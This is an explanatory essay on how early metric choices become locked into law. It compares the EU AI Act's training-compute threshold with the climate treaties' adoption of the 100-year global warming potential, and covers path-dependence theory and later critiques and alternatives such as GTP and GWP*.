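# How early metric choices become locked into AI regulation and treaties

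## What a regulatory metric is and when it counts as locked in

A regulatory metric is a quantity in a law or treaty that determines who a rule covers or how much an action counts under it. For example, governments reporting under the climate treaties convert methane and other gases into an equivalent mass of carbon dioxide using the 100-year global warming potential (GWP100), which compares how much heat a kilogram of each gas traps over a century. In the European Union, a general-purpose AI model is presumed to fall under the AI Act's strictest duties for such models once its training has used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

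Lawmakers and negotiators often choose regulatory metrics early, before much evidence exists. As specialists learn more, some conclude that the choice was poor. A metric is locked in when it stays in force because changing it is difficult or blocked, even though a usable alternative would serve the rule's purpose better. An old metric is not locked in if it is still the best available, or if the people with the power to replace it have looked at the alternatives and found them worse.

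### Why rules rely on proxies

The quantity that lawmakers measure is usually a proxy, something measurable that stands in for what they care about but cannot measure directly. With advanced AI, they worry about what a model can do and what harm might follow, but nobody can test either before the model exists. The number of operations used in training is easier to determine. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, explains that a developer can estimate this number at the planning stage and outsiders can check it against the hardware. Models with more training have generally been more capable, so the number can serve as a proxy for capability and potential harm.

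Officials can measure a proxy precisely and still be measuring the wrong thing. *Measuring the right thing* (Buijsman and Veluwenkamp, 2025) breaks the choice of a metric into steps. People start from a broad concept such as fairness, choose a particular conception of it, such as equal access to a service, and then look for a number that captures that conception. They have to justify the judgment they make at each step.

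Buijsman and Veluwenkamp use the example of software that decides on loans. A regulator could call it fair if it approves the same share of applicants in every group, or if it wrongly approves the same share of those who would fail to repay in every group. Mathematicians have proved that in virtually all cases no system can do best on all the common fairness measures at once, so someone has to choose. In simulations that Buijsman and Veluwenkamp cite, equal approval rates led lenders to give disadvantaged groups many loans they could not afford. In a substantial number of runs, the defaults did more harm than the extra credit did good. Equal rates of wrong approval did not produce that gap in defaults between groups. A real loan market might behave differently, but the simulations show how a plausible definition of fairness can hurt the people it is meant to help.

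Companies that choose their own metrics are tempted to report selectively. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp give the example of greenwashing, where a firm publishes only the environmental figures that make it look good. Fixing a metric by law removes that freedom, but it also binds everyone to any mistakes the drafters made.

### Quantity, method and threshold

A metric in law has up to three layers, which are the quantity measured, the method of calculating it, and the threshold at which duties begin. In an imaginary labour law for firms with more than 50 employees, the quantity is staff and the threshold is 50. The method covers whether a part-timer counts as one employee or half, and whether a firm counts its staff on a single day or averages over a year. Parliament could raise the threshold to 100 without changing how part-timers are counted. The labour ministry could also start counting part-timers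 as halves, which would exempt many firms even if the threshold stayed at 50.

In the climate case, the choice of a 100-year period is part of the method, and a treaty can also set emission targets in the resulting unit. For AI models, the method can matter as much as the threshold. Erben and colleagues consider a developer who trains ten models with 10^25 operations each and joins them into one. Adding everything up gives 10^26 operations, while counting only the largest component gives 10^25, so two careful people who agree on the quantity and the threshold can still get counts that differ tenfold. Erben and colleagues recommend counting only the largest, but concede that a developer could then hide operations by combining one large model with many slightly smaller ones. They would also leave out experiments that the developer abandoned. Their principle would exclude the operations spent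 producing synthetic data, meaning training text that another model has written, but a recital of the AI Act lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count.

The layers can also become outdated at different rates. Officials may update a threshold every few years while the underlying quantity stops tracking what they want to control. The metric is then locked in at the level of the quantity, no matter how often the threshold is amended.

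### Operations and training compute

The AI rules use the floating-point operation (FLOP) as their unit. A FLOP is one arithmetic step in a computer, such as an addition or a multiplication. Training compute is the total number of these operations used to train a model, while a chip's speed is the number it performs per second (FLOP/s).

There is a simple way to estimate it for language models. A model of this kind contains a large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters, and learns from text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To process one token, the computer performs about two operations for each parameter. It then works backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as many operations again, or four per parameter. Together that makes six, and so

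C = 6 × N × D

where C is training compute, N the number of active parameters and D the number of training tokens. The word "active" matters because some models use only part of themselves on any given token, and the idle parameters cost nothing.

Llama 3.1 405B, a model that Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and uses all of them on every token. With about 15.6 trillion training tokens the formula gives

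6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

The formula leaves out the computation needed to relate the tokens in a passage to one another, which grows with the length of the passage. Most of Llama's training used passages of about 8,000 tokens, and only about 5 per cent used passages of 131,000. According to Erben and colleagues, a detailed count that includes this computation comes to 4.06 × 10^25, about 6 per cent more than the formula gives. Both figures are roughly four times the European threshold, so the omission doesn't affect whether Llama exceeds it. But an extra 6 per cent could put a model just under the threshold over it, and Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators allow a margin of error.

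A regulator can also estimate the figure from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the length of the training run and the share of peak speed they reached. Meta used 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak of close to 10^15 FLOP/s. One chip running at its peak would need about 1,200 years to perform 3.8 × 10^25 operations. The whole cluster would need about 67 days at 40 per cent of peak, the middle of the usual range. The hardware method includes every operation the machines perform, so it cannot separate work that counts from work that does not. The formula can separate them, but to use it an inspector needs to know the size of the model and of its training data, which developers may prefer to keep secret.

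### Path dependence

The idea that an early choice can outlast its reasons comes from economics, where it is called path dependence. An early choice makes later choices easier or harder. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, imagined an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers may use either side of the road. Each side becomes more attractive as more people drive on it. Once one side gets far enough ahead, everyone uses it, and it may have got ahead for a reason as minor as a dog running into the road.

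Arthur then built a model of the process. Two technologies, A and B, compete for buyers who arrive in random order. Half the buyers start out preferring A and half B. For a buyer of the first kind, A is worth a + r × n_A and B is worth b + r × n_B. Here a and b are the buyer's own valuations (a is the larger), n_A and n_B are the numbers of people who have already chosen each technology, and r is what each earlier adopter adds to its value. At first everyone follows their own taste. But a buyer who prefers A will do better with B as soon as

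n_B − n_A > (a − b) / r.

If the preference for A is worth 5 and each adopter adds 1, even buyers who prefer A choose B once it leads by six adopters. From then on every buyer chooses B, and its lead only grows. With a different order of arrivals, A would have won. The process does not guarantee that the better technology wins, and a small subsidy that would have tipped the balance early on has no effect later.

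*Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) describes how a keyboard layout became locked in. Christopher Sholes rearranged the keys of his typewriter until its metal arms jammed less often, which produced a layout close to QWERTY, and the manufacturer Remington took over the machine in 1873. At the start of the 1880s, the United States probably had no more than about 5,000 QWERTY machines, and rival designs that did not jam in the same way were appearing. Teachers then developed touch typing on Remington's layout. Employers wanted machines that trained typists could use, and typists wanted to learn the layout that most employers had. Manufacturers could change their keyboards cheaply, but typists could not easily relearn a layout, so manufacturers adopted QWERTY. By the mid-1890s, David argued, the industry had settled on "the wrong system".

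Laws have users, though not buyers in this sense. *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?* (David, 1994) compares the codes people use to communicate within an organisation with long-lived capital equipment, and a reporting unit is one such code. *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, by the political scientist Pierson (2000), adopts Arthur's list of conditions that make a choice self-reinforcing. Each condition has a fairly plain counterpart for a regulatory metric. Registers and reporting systems have set-up costs. Staff in agencies and companies learn to work with the unit. The unit becomes more valuable as other governments adopt it, because their figures become comparable. Companies also plan on the assumption that it will stay, which gives them a reason to defend it.

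Pierson thought politics more prone to lock-in than markets are. A badly designed agency has no rivals to drive it out of business. The burdens of switching come immediately, while the benefits often arrive under a later government. He quotes David Stockman, Ronald Reagan's budget director, who in 1981 refused to spend "a lot of political capital on some other guy's problem" in 2010. Drafters also make rules hard to change on purpose, to tie their opponents' hands or to make their own promises believable. But governments, unlike Arthur's drivers and David's typists, can order everyone to switch on the same day. Pierson's example is Britain's move to the metric system. He considers it a modest example because the costs of switching were fairly low and the main difficulty was getting everyone to move together.

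### The objection that change may not be worth it

In *The Fable of the Keys*, the economists Liebowitz and Margolis (1990) reexamined the typing experiments and the early competition between keyboards. They found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was worse than the Dvorak keyboard, which David had held up as superior. If they are right, QWERTY, the best-known case of lock-in, survived because it was about as good as any other keyboard.

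Liebowitz and Margolis made a more general argument, one that does not depend on keyboards, in their 1995 paper *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*. It distinguishes three situations that other writers had treated as one. In the first, an early choice lasts and does no harm. In the second, the choice turns out badly but nobody could have known at the time, so it is regrettable but not a failure of judgment. In the third, people know of a better option that is worth its cost and still don't take it. They see only the third as a real challenge to standard economics, and they think it is rare. They argue that the cost of getting everyone to switch is a cost like any other, and that when it exceeds the gain, keeping the early choice is the right decision. In their own test case, home video, an early lead did not decide the outcome. Sony's Betamax was on sale two years before its rival VHS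 reached American shops in 1977, but VHS tapes recorded for longer, and within months VHS was outselling Betamax.

The critics' case against inferior lock-in may not fully carry over to law, because much of it rests on people who can profit from a better standard. A patent holder can afford to subsidise the first users, and an investor can wait for the returns. Pierson replied that nobody can take out a patent on a better institution. Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) limited their own claim to private markets, where they wrote that allegations of inferior lock-in lacked empirical support, and added that "in nonmarket contexts less is known".

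Even so, replacing a metric can mean reopening a treaty, breaking a long series of comparable data or upsetting investments that companies made in good faith. A flaw is only part of what lock-in requires, since the metric must also be hard to replace. A metric's survival is weak evidence that it is worth keeping, because the officials and companies who would bear the burden of changing it are often not the people who suffer from the flaw.

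Four questions follow from this dispute, and anyone can put them to any metric in law:

1. When did specialists know about the flaw? If they learned of it only after the rule was in force, the original choice may have been reasonable, and the time to account for is what came afterwards. If they knew beforehand, the drafters' reasons need explaining too.

2. Was there a usable alternative? Officials must have been able to calculate it from data they could get, and it must have served the purpose of the rule better by enough to justify the cost of switching. A formula that works only in a research paper does not qualify.

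3. Was there a legal route to change? An agency may have the power to amend a number by itself, or every party to a treaty may have to agree. The route may also differ by layer, so that a threshold is easy to move and the quantity is not.

4. What happened? Governments may have replaced the metric, revised one layer of it, reviewed it and kept it, or never looked at it again. Their reasons matter here. A body that compared the alternatives and judged the switch too expensive fits Liebowitz and Margolis's account. A better proposal that died for want of unanimity, or that nobody had an interest in making, fits Pierson's.

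## How GWP100 became the unit of climate treaties

When governments began negotiating climate treaties in the early 1990s, they wanted to add up each country's emissions of several gases. A tonne of methane affects the climate differently from a tonne of carbon dioxide, so they needed a way to convert between them. Climate scientists had published one in 1990, largely as an illustration, with a choice of three time periods. In 1997, industrialised countries accepted binding limits measured with the 100-year version, GWP100.

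### How the calculation works

A global warming potential compares two imaginary releases of gas. The calculation begins with radiative forcing, a change in the balance between the energy that the Earth absorbs from the sun and the energy that it sends back to space. Greenhouse gases hold back outgoing heat, so their forcing is positive. Scientists suppose that someone releases a kilogram of a gas all at once, in what they call a pulse, and work out how much forcing it causes in each following year as it disappears from the air. They add up this forcing over a chosen number of years, the time horizon H. Then they do the same for a kilogram of carbon dioxide and divide the first sum by the second. Fuglestvedt, Reisinger and Korecha (2023), in *Overview*, a presentation to climate negotiators, write this as

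GWP_i(H) = ∫₀ᴴ RF_i(t) dt ÷ ∫₀ᴴ RF_CO₂(t) dt

where RF_i(t) is the forcing from gas i at time t after its release. Carbon dioxide has a value of 1 at every horizon. Multiplying the mass of any other gas by its value gives its CO2-equivalent.

GWP100 gives equal weight to the heat trapped in each of the first 100 years after an emission and ignores any heat trapped later, as *Global Warming Potentials and Other Metrics for Comparing Different Emissions* (2007) explains. That text is from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. GWP100 also measures only trapped heat and not the resulting change in temperature, which became one of the critics' main complaints.

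In its 1995 assessment, the IPCC counted one tonne of methane as equivalent to 56 tonnes of carbon dioxide over 20 years, 21 over 100 years and 6.5 over 500 years. Suppose a government can afford to cut emissions by either one tonne of methane or 30 tonnes of carbon dioxide. It should cut the methane if it uses the 20-year value, but the carbon dioxide if it uses either of the others.

Methane's GWP falls over longer time horizons because methane lasts only roughly 12 years in the air on average. A pulse of methane causes about four-fifths of its warming in the first 20 years and nearly all of it within 100. Between year 20 and year 100, methane's cumulative warming grows by less than a quarter, while carbon dioxide's more than triples. Lashof and Ahuja (1990) published one of the earliest indices of this kind, using a formula for carbon dioxide in which more than a third of a pulse is still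 in the air after a century.

The calculation needs some kind of limit. In the version of the formula that Lashof and Ahuja started from, 13 per cent of the carbon dioxide never left the air, so its total forcing over all time was infinite. They gave that share a lifetime of 1,000 years instead, and said the figure was arbitrary.

The choice of time horizon can change a country's total emissions in CO2-equivalent. Skodvin (1999), in *Making climate change negotiable*, reports that the total for New Zealand, which emits a lot of methane, falls by 70 per cent when the horizon moves from 20 to 500 years, even though the country emits the same gases in the same amounts. The total would fall by 88 per cent for a country that emitted only methane and would not change for one that emitted only carbon dioxide.

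Every input to the calculation except the time horizon is a matter of physics or chemistry: how strongly each gas absorbs heat, how long it lasts, what it turns into and what else is in the atmosphere. Researchers can improve their estimates of these, but they can't settle by measurement how much a government should care about warming in 20 years compared with warming in 400.

### From illustration to treaty unit

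Climate scientists had a precedent in ozone depletion potentials, which researchers had already calculated to compare chemicals by the damage they do to the ozone layer. Skodvin, relying on the climate scientists Steven Smith and Tom Wigley, credits Rogers and Stephens with introducing the first numerical index for greenhouse gases in 1988.

Two years later the IPCC included global warming potentials in its first assessment report. In passages that Fuglestvedt and colleagues quote, the report stressed that "there is no universally accepted methodology for combining all the relevant factors". It adopted a simple approach "to illustrate the difficulties inherent in the concept", and offered horizons of 20, 100 and 500 years as candidates for discussion that "should not be considered as having any special significance". Keith Shine, a lead author of the chapter, recalled in *Historical Overview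 and Background*, a 2014 talk to negotiators, that the IPCC had based this view on a very limited literature. He described himself as partly "to blame" for the index.

In 1992 governments adopted the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), under which their calculations were supposed to reflect how much each gas contributed to climate change. The Intergovernmental Negotiating Committee, which was preparing the convention's first conference, had to find a method. In *Methodologies to calculate the contributions of different gases to climate change* (1993), its secretariat acknowledged that scientists considered their work preliminary, but added that policy makers would "soon need agreed reference values that are simple to use". The secretariat asked governments which time horizon they preferred, suggesting 20, 50, 100 or 500 years or some other figure. The only table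 of values in the main text used 100 years.

That table put methane at 11, about half the 1995 figure. In 1990 the IPCC had published estimates of methane's indirect effects, the warming from other gases that methane helps to form. In 1992 it advised against using those estimates because they were too uncertain, but by 1995 it had included indirect effects again. The secretariat attached the IPCC's 1992 discussion of these problems to its note to delegates, including the conclusion that "great care must be exercised" in applying the index to policy.

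In February 1994 the Intergovernmental Negotiating Committee allowed countries to use global warming potentials provisionally, and asked the IPCC for values at 20, 50, 100, 200 and 500 years. By the following January its secretariat had settled on the 100-year values. The committee's *Methodological issues* (1995) proposed them without giving a reason, and reported a typical uncertainty of 35 per cent in either direction.

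Delegates discussed the proposal in New York that February. The European Union, Japan, Australia and the United States supported using global warming potentials, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 6–17 February 1995* (1995), which mentions no argument over the time horizon. New Zealand asked about short-lived gases and how scientists could reduce the uncertainty. Bert Bolin, the IPCC's chair, answered that the index was useful even though it could not include short-lived gases, the Bulletin reported.

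The chairs of the working group then redrafted the text in a document also titled *Methodological issues* (Intergovernmental Negotiating Committee, 1995). Under the redraft, countries that used the index "should", rather than "may", use the 100-year values. In the January draft, governments had promised to reconsider paragraphs (a) and (b) at a later session, and (b) was the paragraph on global warming potentials. The chairs inserted a new paragraph before it, making it (c), but apparently by mistake they didn't update the promise, which no longer covered global warming potentials. This probably made little difference, because governments returned to the subject in each of the next two years.

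At their first conference, in Berlin in April 1995, the convention's members adopted the new wording on global warming potentials as part of decision 4/CP.1. The wording, printed in the UNFCCC's *Report of the Conference of the Parties on its first session* (1995), lets countries choose whether to use the index. Those that do should use the 100-year values, and may also report figures for another horizon. A second decision, in 1996, kept the index optional but tied any use of it to a 100-year horizon, according to the chronology in the UNFCCC's *Common metrics*.

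The Kyoto Protocol of December 1997 gave GWP100 legal force. It required industrialised countries to keep their emissions of six gases or groups of gases, added together in CO2-equivalent, within a fixed amount for the years 2008 to 2012 (UNFCCC, 1998). In decision 2/CP.3, adopted the same day, governments reaffirmed the 100-year values from the IPCC's 1995 assessment. A country could also calculate its emissions with another time horizon, but "for information purposes only".

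### Why 100 years

The secretariat's proposal and the Berlin and Kyoto decisions give no reason for choosing 100 years. Skodvin calls the choice arbitrary. Shine saw no compelling scientific argument for 100 years over the other horizons, and described its use as arguably an "accident of birth". He wondered whether negotiators had just taken the middle value. That would fit, since 100 was the middle of the three horizons that the IPCC published in 1990 and of the five that negotiators requested in 1994.

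Delegates could have chosen a time horizon on scientific grounds. The IPCC wrote in 1992 that no single horizon was ideal for every use, but that the choice "need not be totally arbitrary". Skodvin reproduces a 1992 World Meteorological Organization table that matches horizons to concerns. It gives about 100 years for the maximum rise in temperature, 20 to 50 years for how fast temperatures rise, and more than 100 years for the maximum rise in sea level.

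So a government that cared most about peak warming had a defensible reason to prefer 100 years. The published record doesn't show any government giving that reason, or any other. Delegates may have discussed the choice in unrecorded meetings, and countries with a lot of livestock had an obvious interest in it. The middle-value explanation is plausible but still a guess, even from someone as close to the events as Shine.

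### Skodvin's account of the adoption

Skodvin, a political scientist in Oslo, was mainly interested in why governments adopted the index so readily. Her explanation starts with the cost of cutting emissions, which varies by country and by gas. Carbon dioxide was the hardest gas to cut because it came from activities central to every industrial economy. If the gases were interchangeable, a government could admit that climate change was a problem without committing to cut carbon dioxide in particular. The United States, among others, would accept the convention only with this flexibility. The Kyoto Protocol's trading schemes later relied on the same index, since they let a country pay for reductions abroad in whichever gas was cheapest.

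Governments endorsed the IPCC's index almost as soon as the panel published it, and Skodvin argues that scientists then lost control of it. They put more and more work into refining the values, and much less into asking whether the index was a good measure of the gases' effect on the climate. Shine's figures support this. The IPCC calculated values for about 20 gases in its first report, about 40 in its second and about 90 in its third, and did not pursue an alternative index in any of them. By Skodvin's account, Smith and Wigley carried out the first rigorous test of the index only in 1996, and advised against using it for policy analysis.

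Scientists only partly lost control of the metric. Governments quickly liked the idea of an exchange rate between gases, but they took five years to adopt GWP100 for optional reporting and seven to make it binding. Scientists also helped promote it, as Bolin did in New York. Shine suspected some "mutual satisfaction" between the IPCC and policy makers, which may have kept both from looking for alternatives.

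At the time of Kyoto, the IPCC had assessed no metric other than GWP, and Skodvin concedes that the critics had not come up with a better one. Governments could have picked another horizon, but it is hard to say that 20 or 500 years would have served them better, because the Protocol had no temperature goal to judge them against. In 1997, GWP100 was an early choice with known weaknesses, but it was not yet locked in, because no usable alternative would clearly have done the job better.

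### What Article 5.3 let governments change

The Kyoto negotiators expected the science to improve, and Article 5.3 of the Protocol set out how global warming potentials could be updated. Countries had to use the values that the IPCC had accepted and the Kyoto conference had agreed. The Protocol's members, meeting as its governing body, had to review the value for each gas regularly and revise it "as appropriate", but any revision would apply only to limits for periods adopted after that revision.

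The 100-year horizon is in decision 2/CP.3, not in the article itself. Governments could therefore give methane a new value without amending the treaty, and could arguably have changed the horizon in the same way, since a 20-year global warming potential is still a global warming potential. A different kind of index, such as one based on temperature, would have been harder to fit under the article's wording and would probably have required an amendment.

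Limiting revisions to later periods meant that a country could not miss its target just because the metric had changed. For example, a country might have emitted 60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide and 1 million tonnes of methane in 1990, and promised to cut its total by 8 per cent. With methane counted as 21 times its weight in carbon dioxide, the total was 81 million tonnes of CO2-equivalent and the limit 74.5 million. Cutting methane by 40 per cent, with no change in carbon dioxide, would bring the country down to 72.6 million tonnes, within its limit. But if the other governments switched to the 500-year value of 6.5 halfway through, its starting point would become 66.5 million tonnes and its limit 61.2 million, and the same cuts would leave it over the limit at 63.9 million. Article 5.2 contains the same protection against new methods of estimating emissions, so the drafters seem to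 have applied a general rule that the way emissions were measured should not change once countries had accepted their limits.

The protection slowed revision. Governments had agreed in Kyoto on their limits for 2008 to 2012, so the 1995 values would apply to those limits whatever scientists learned in the meantime. The governing body could not meet until the Protocol took effect on 16 February 2005, more than seven years after Kyoto. Article 3.9 then required governments to start considering the next set of limits by the end of that year.

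A revised value also applied only to new limits. Governments could set these only by amending Annex B, which lists each country's limit as a percentage, and Article 21 required the written consent of the country concerned. A country that disliked a new value for methane could therefore escape it by refusing the new limit. In 2011, governments revised the values for the period after 2012 but kept the 100-year horizon.

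## What critics found wrong with GWP100 and what the error costs

By 2011, scientists and economists had been arguing over GWP100 for two decades. Its critics disagreed about what should replace it, and even about whether it gave methane too much or too little weight.

### Trapped heat and temperature

GWP100 measures trapped heat, but the climate goals that governments have since adopted are about temperature. The two can differ a lot for a short-lived gas such as methane. Most of the heat that methane traps early on has escaped back to space by the end of the 100-year period, but GWP100 still counts all of it. Shine described this to negotiators as a "strong memory" of short-lived emissions.

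In 2005 he and his colleagues proposed an alternative, the global temperature-change potential (GTP). It compares the warming that remains at the end of the horizon:

GTP_i(H) = ΔT_i(H) ÷ ΔT_CO₂(H)

where ΔT_i(H) is the change in global temperature H years after the release of a kilogram of gas i. Little of methane's warming remains after a century. Abernethy and Jackson (2022), in *Global temperature goals should determine the time horizons for greenhouse gas emission metrics*, put methane's 100-year GTP at about 5, compared with 28 for GWP100.

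One reply is that the GTP is more uncertain, because calculating it requires an estimate of how strongly the planet warms in response to trapped heat. Another is that switching from heat to temperature makes little difference by itself. Abernethy and Jackson also calculated an index that adds up temperature over the horizon. With a 58-year horizon, it values methane at 43, close to the GWP's 42, while the GTP's value is only 9. The large difference therefore comes from whether an index adds up all the years or uses only the last one. Adding up the years suits harms that accumulate, such as rising seas, while a single year is enough for measuring the height of a temperature peak.

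### Present and future harm

Choosing a time horizon also means judging how much future harm matters. *Metrics for aggregating the climate effects of different emissions* (Tol et al., 2012) showed that the GWP is a special case of an index of climate damage. The special case assumes that damage is proportional to forcing, that gas concentrations stay constant, and that harm counts equally whenever it occurs up to the horizon and not at all after it.

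Economists usually discount future harm instead, reducing its weight by a fixed percentage for each year of delay. Abernethy and Jackson cite a study by Marcus Sarofim and Michael Giordano, who found that a 100-year horizon corresponds to a discount rate of about 3.3 per cent. At that rate, harm 50 years away counts for about a fifth of the same harm today. Many economic studies of climate change use similar rates, so GWP100 is less unusual than its sharp cut-off suggests. But a minister who thinks future generations deserve more weight would not find the discount rate stated in the treaty.

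### The temperature goal and its date

Unlike the Kyoto Protocol, the Paris Agreement of 2015 has a temperature goal. Governments agreed to hold warming well below 2°C and to try to limit it to 1.5°C.

The economists Alan Manne and Richard Richels had already shown in 2001 how a limit of this kind could determine the exchange rate between gases. They used a model of the economy and the climate to find the cheapest way to stay within the limit. The model gives each gas a price in each year, which is the amount worth paying to avoid emitting one more tonne. Dividing methane's price by carbon dioxide's gives the exchange rate, now known as the global cost potential.

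This rate rises as the limit approaches. Methane has an average lifetime of 12 years, so about two-thirds of a pulse is still in the air after five years but only about 4 per cent after 40. Methane emitted shortly before the temperature reaches its limit therefore does much more to push it over than methane emitted long before. A fixed number cannot reflect this change. The drawback is that the rate depends on guesses about future technology, costs and discount rates, so competent modellers will get different numbers.

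Edwards and Trancik (2014), in *Climate impacts of energy technologies depend on emissions timing*, tested GWP100 against a forcing limit of 3 watts per square metre, which corresponds to about 2°C of eventual warming. They used five scenarios in which forcing levelled off between 2039 and 2054. When methane made up 5 per cent of the permitted emissions and was converted with GWP100, forcing passed the limit. In another test, the world's transport ran on an energy source with the same ratio of methane to carbon dioxide emissions as compressed natural gas. Forcing then exceeded the limit by almost 5 per cent, or by 12 per cent if methane kept its existing share of global CO2-equivalent emissions.

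They also compared individual technologies, using an index of the forcing that each gas would cause in the year when total forcing had to stop rising. At first, cars running on natural gas did less damage per kilometre than petrol cars. In the middle scenario they became worse after 11 years, or after 24 years if less methane leaked. Under GWP100, natural gas cars look better in every year. For electricity, however, gas remained better than coal under the index, although its impact rose from 53 to 82 per cent of coal's.

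Abernethy and Jackson kept the GWP formula but took its horizon from the temperature goal. They collected 213 scenarios, from ten models, in which temperature peaks during this century, and fitted a straight line to the results:

year of peak = 1943 + 68 × peak warming in °C.

The line puts a 1.5°C peak in 2045 and a 2°C peak in 2079. Counting from 2021, the horizons are 24 and 58 years, which give methane values of 75 and 42, respectively, instead of 28. If the line could be extended that far, a 100-year horizon would match a peak of about 2.6°C.

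These horizons are less precise than they look. For 1.5°C, Abernethy and Jackson expect nine in ten future scenarios to give a horizon between 7 and 41 years. No physical law requires the line to be straight, although fitting a curve instead moved the peak by less than two years. The method also leaves out warming after the peak. The horizon shrinks every year, and for the 1.5°C goal it is 19 years in 2026.

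The critics' results differ on whether GWP100 gives methane too much or too little weight. Abernethy and Jackson think that temperature indices suit a temperature goal better than the GWP does. For a 2°C peak, their GTP for methane is 9, so GWP100 overvalues methane about threefold. Their goal-based GWP for the same peak is 42, so GWP100 undervalues it by a third. The two indices both give methane more weight than GWP100 does only for 1.5°C, where they are 41 and 75.

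### Equal cuts with unequal effects

Emissions cuts that are equal in CO2-equivalent tonnes can affect temperature differently, depending on which gas is cut. *Climate implications of GWP-based reductions in greenhouse gas emissions* (Fuglestvedt, Berntsen and colleagues, 2000) used a simple climate model to compare two cuts that were the same size when measured with GWP100. One scenario reduced only carbon dioxide, and the other reduced short-lived gases, mainly methane. The size and speed of the temperature change differed greatly between the two.

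The IPCC (2007) explained that emission cuts with a large share of methane lower temperature less towards the end of the century than cuts of carbon dioxide alone with the same CO2-equivalent total. Abernethy and Jackson cite a more recent estimate that pathways with identical CO2-equivalent emissions can differ in warming by as much as 0.17°C, about a third of the gap between the 1.5°C and 2°C Paris limits.

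Reilly, Prinn and colleagues (1999) had reached a more reassuring result in *Multi-gas assessment of the Kyoto Protocol*. They extended the Kyoto limits to 2100 without tightening them, and compared a strategy covering all the gases with one that cut only carbon dioxide. The effects on climate differed little. Another version of the study, *Multi Gas Assessment of the Kyoto Protocol*, attributes this mainly to the similar mix of emissions under the two strategies.

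The two results are compatible because Fuglestvedt, Berntsen and colleagues compared two very different packages, while Reilly and colleagues compared strategies that left the mix much the same. The error in GWP100 grows with the amount of one gas that governments trade for another, so it could be minor under Kyoto's modest limits and larger under deep cuts.

### GWP*

Equal cuts in methane and carbon dioxide have different effects because methane breaks down and most carbon dioxide does not. A herd of cattle that emits the same amount of methane every year eventually stops raising the concentration, because methane breaks down as fast as the herd adds it. Steady carbon dioxide emissions from a power station accumulate, so warming continues. Starting a new herd therefore resembles a large one-off release of carbon dioxide, while keeping an existing herd resembles a small continuing release.

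Myles Allen, a physicist at Oxford, and his colleagues turned this comparison into a method that they named GWP* in 2018. Cain, Lynch and colleagues (2019), in *Improved calculation of warming-equivalent emissions for short-lived climate pollutants*, added a term for the slow part of the climate's response. Smith, Cain and Allen (2021), in *Further improvement of warming-equivalent emissions calculation*, then rescaled the result:

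E = g × [(1 − s) × H × ΔM/Δt + s × M]

M is this year's methane emissions in CO2-equivalent, calculated with GWP100, and ΔM is the change in M over the past Δt years. H is 100 and Δt is 20. The weight s, set at 0.25, determines how much the result depends on the change in emissions and how much on their current level. The value of s is based on the rate at which carbon dioxide's forcing would decline if emissions stopped, about 0.33 per cent a year. The scaling factor g is calculated from s and equals 1.13.

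With these values, the expression in brackets is 4 times today's emissions minus 3.75 times those of 20 years ago. Multiplying by g gives 4.54 and 4.25, and multiplying again by 28 gives 127 and 119 for each tonne of methane. Smith and colleagues print 4.53 and 4.25, and for methane

E(t) = 128 × m(t) − 120 × m(t − 20)

where m is methane in tonnes. They attribute the leftover discrepancies to rounding. The gap between the two methane coefficients, which determines the result for constant emissions, is 8 either way.

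Suppose a country emitted 1 million tonnes of methane a year two decades ago. The table shows this year's emissions under both methods, in millions of tonnes, for that country and for one that had no methane source then.

| Methane 20 years ago | Methane now | GWP100 result | GWP* result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 (constant) | 28 | 8 |
| 1 | 0.97 (down 3%) | 27.2 | 4.2 |
| 1 | 0.9375 (down 6.25%) | 26.3 | 0 |
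| 1 | 0.90 (down 10%) | 25.2 | −4.8 |
| 0 | 1 (new source) | 28 | 128 |

GWP100 gives 3.5 times as much as GWP* for the constant source, but less than a quarter as much for the new source. Dwyer (2025) quotes similar figures from the IPCC in *Q&A*, an explainer for the climate website Carbon Brief. The IPCC found that GWP100 overstates the effect of constant methane emissions by a factor of 3 to 4 and understates the effect of a new source by a factor of 4 to 5 over its first 20 years.

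Over a full century, the two methods give much closer totals. For a new source that emits 1 million tonnes of methane a year, GWP100 counts 28 million tonnes of CO2-equivalent every year, or 2,800 million in all. GWP* counts 128 million tonnes a year for the first 20 years and 8 million a year for the next 80, or 3,200 million in all. GWP100 therefore gets the total for a steady source roughly right, but it counts far too little in the first 20 years and far too much in the next 80.

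A zero in the last column means that the source adds almost no further warming. The source still maintains the warming it has already caused, and shutting it down would let the temperature fall. Critics therefore object to using GWP* in national targets, because it can make a slightly shrinking livestock herd look harmless.

GWP* also has technical limits. Smith and colleagues' scaling factor improved the match with a climate model when emissions fell steeply, but worsened it when emissions stayed high. GWP* tracks temperature better than GWP100, but it counts a tonne of methane from a new farm differently from a tonne from an old one. It therefore cannot give a tonne of methane a single price, and buyers and sellers of emission permits could not simply use it as an exchange rate.

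### What keeping GWP100 costs

An error in the exchange rate between gases makes governments spend money on the wrong cuts. If methane's value is too low, they leave cheap methane cuts undone and pay for expensive carbon dioxide cuts instead. Economists have estimated the waste with integrated assessment models, which combine simplified models of the economy and the climate. The economists set a climate target, use the model to find the cheapest way to reach it under each metric, and compare the total costs.

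Reisinger, Havlik and colleagues (2013), in *Implications of alternative metrics for global mitigation costs and greenhouse gas emissions from agriculture*, used one model to compare the costs of different metrics. A fixed 100-year GTP cost 5 to 20 per cent more than GWP100, while a GTP that changed as the target year approached cost about 5 per cent less. *Economic impacts of alternative greenhouse gas emission metrics* (Strefler, Luderer and colleagues, 2014) found that the choice of metric had a relatively small effect on global costs and that GWP100 performed well for a 2°C limit. In *Impact of the choice of emission metric on greenhouse gas abatement and costs* (van den Berg, Hof and colleagues, 2015), a 500-year horizon raised costs by about 20 per cent, and the changing GTP did not necessarily lower them.

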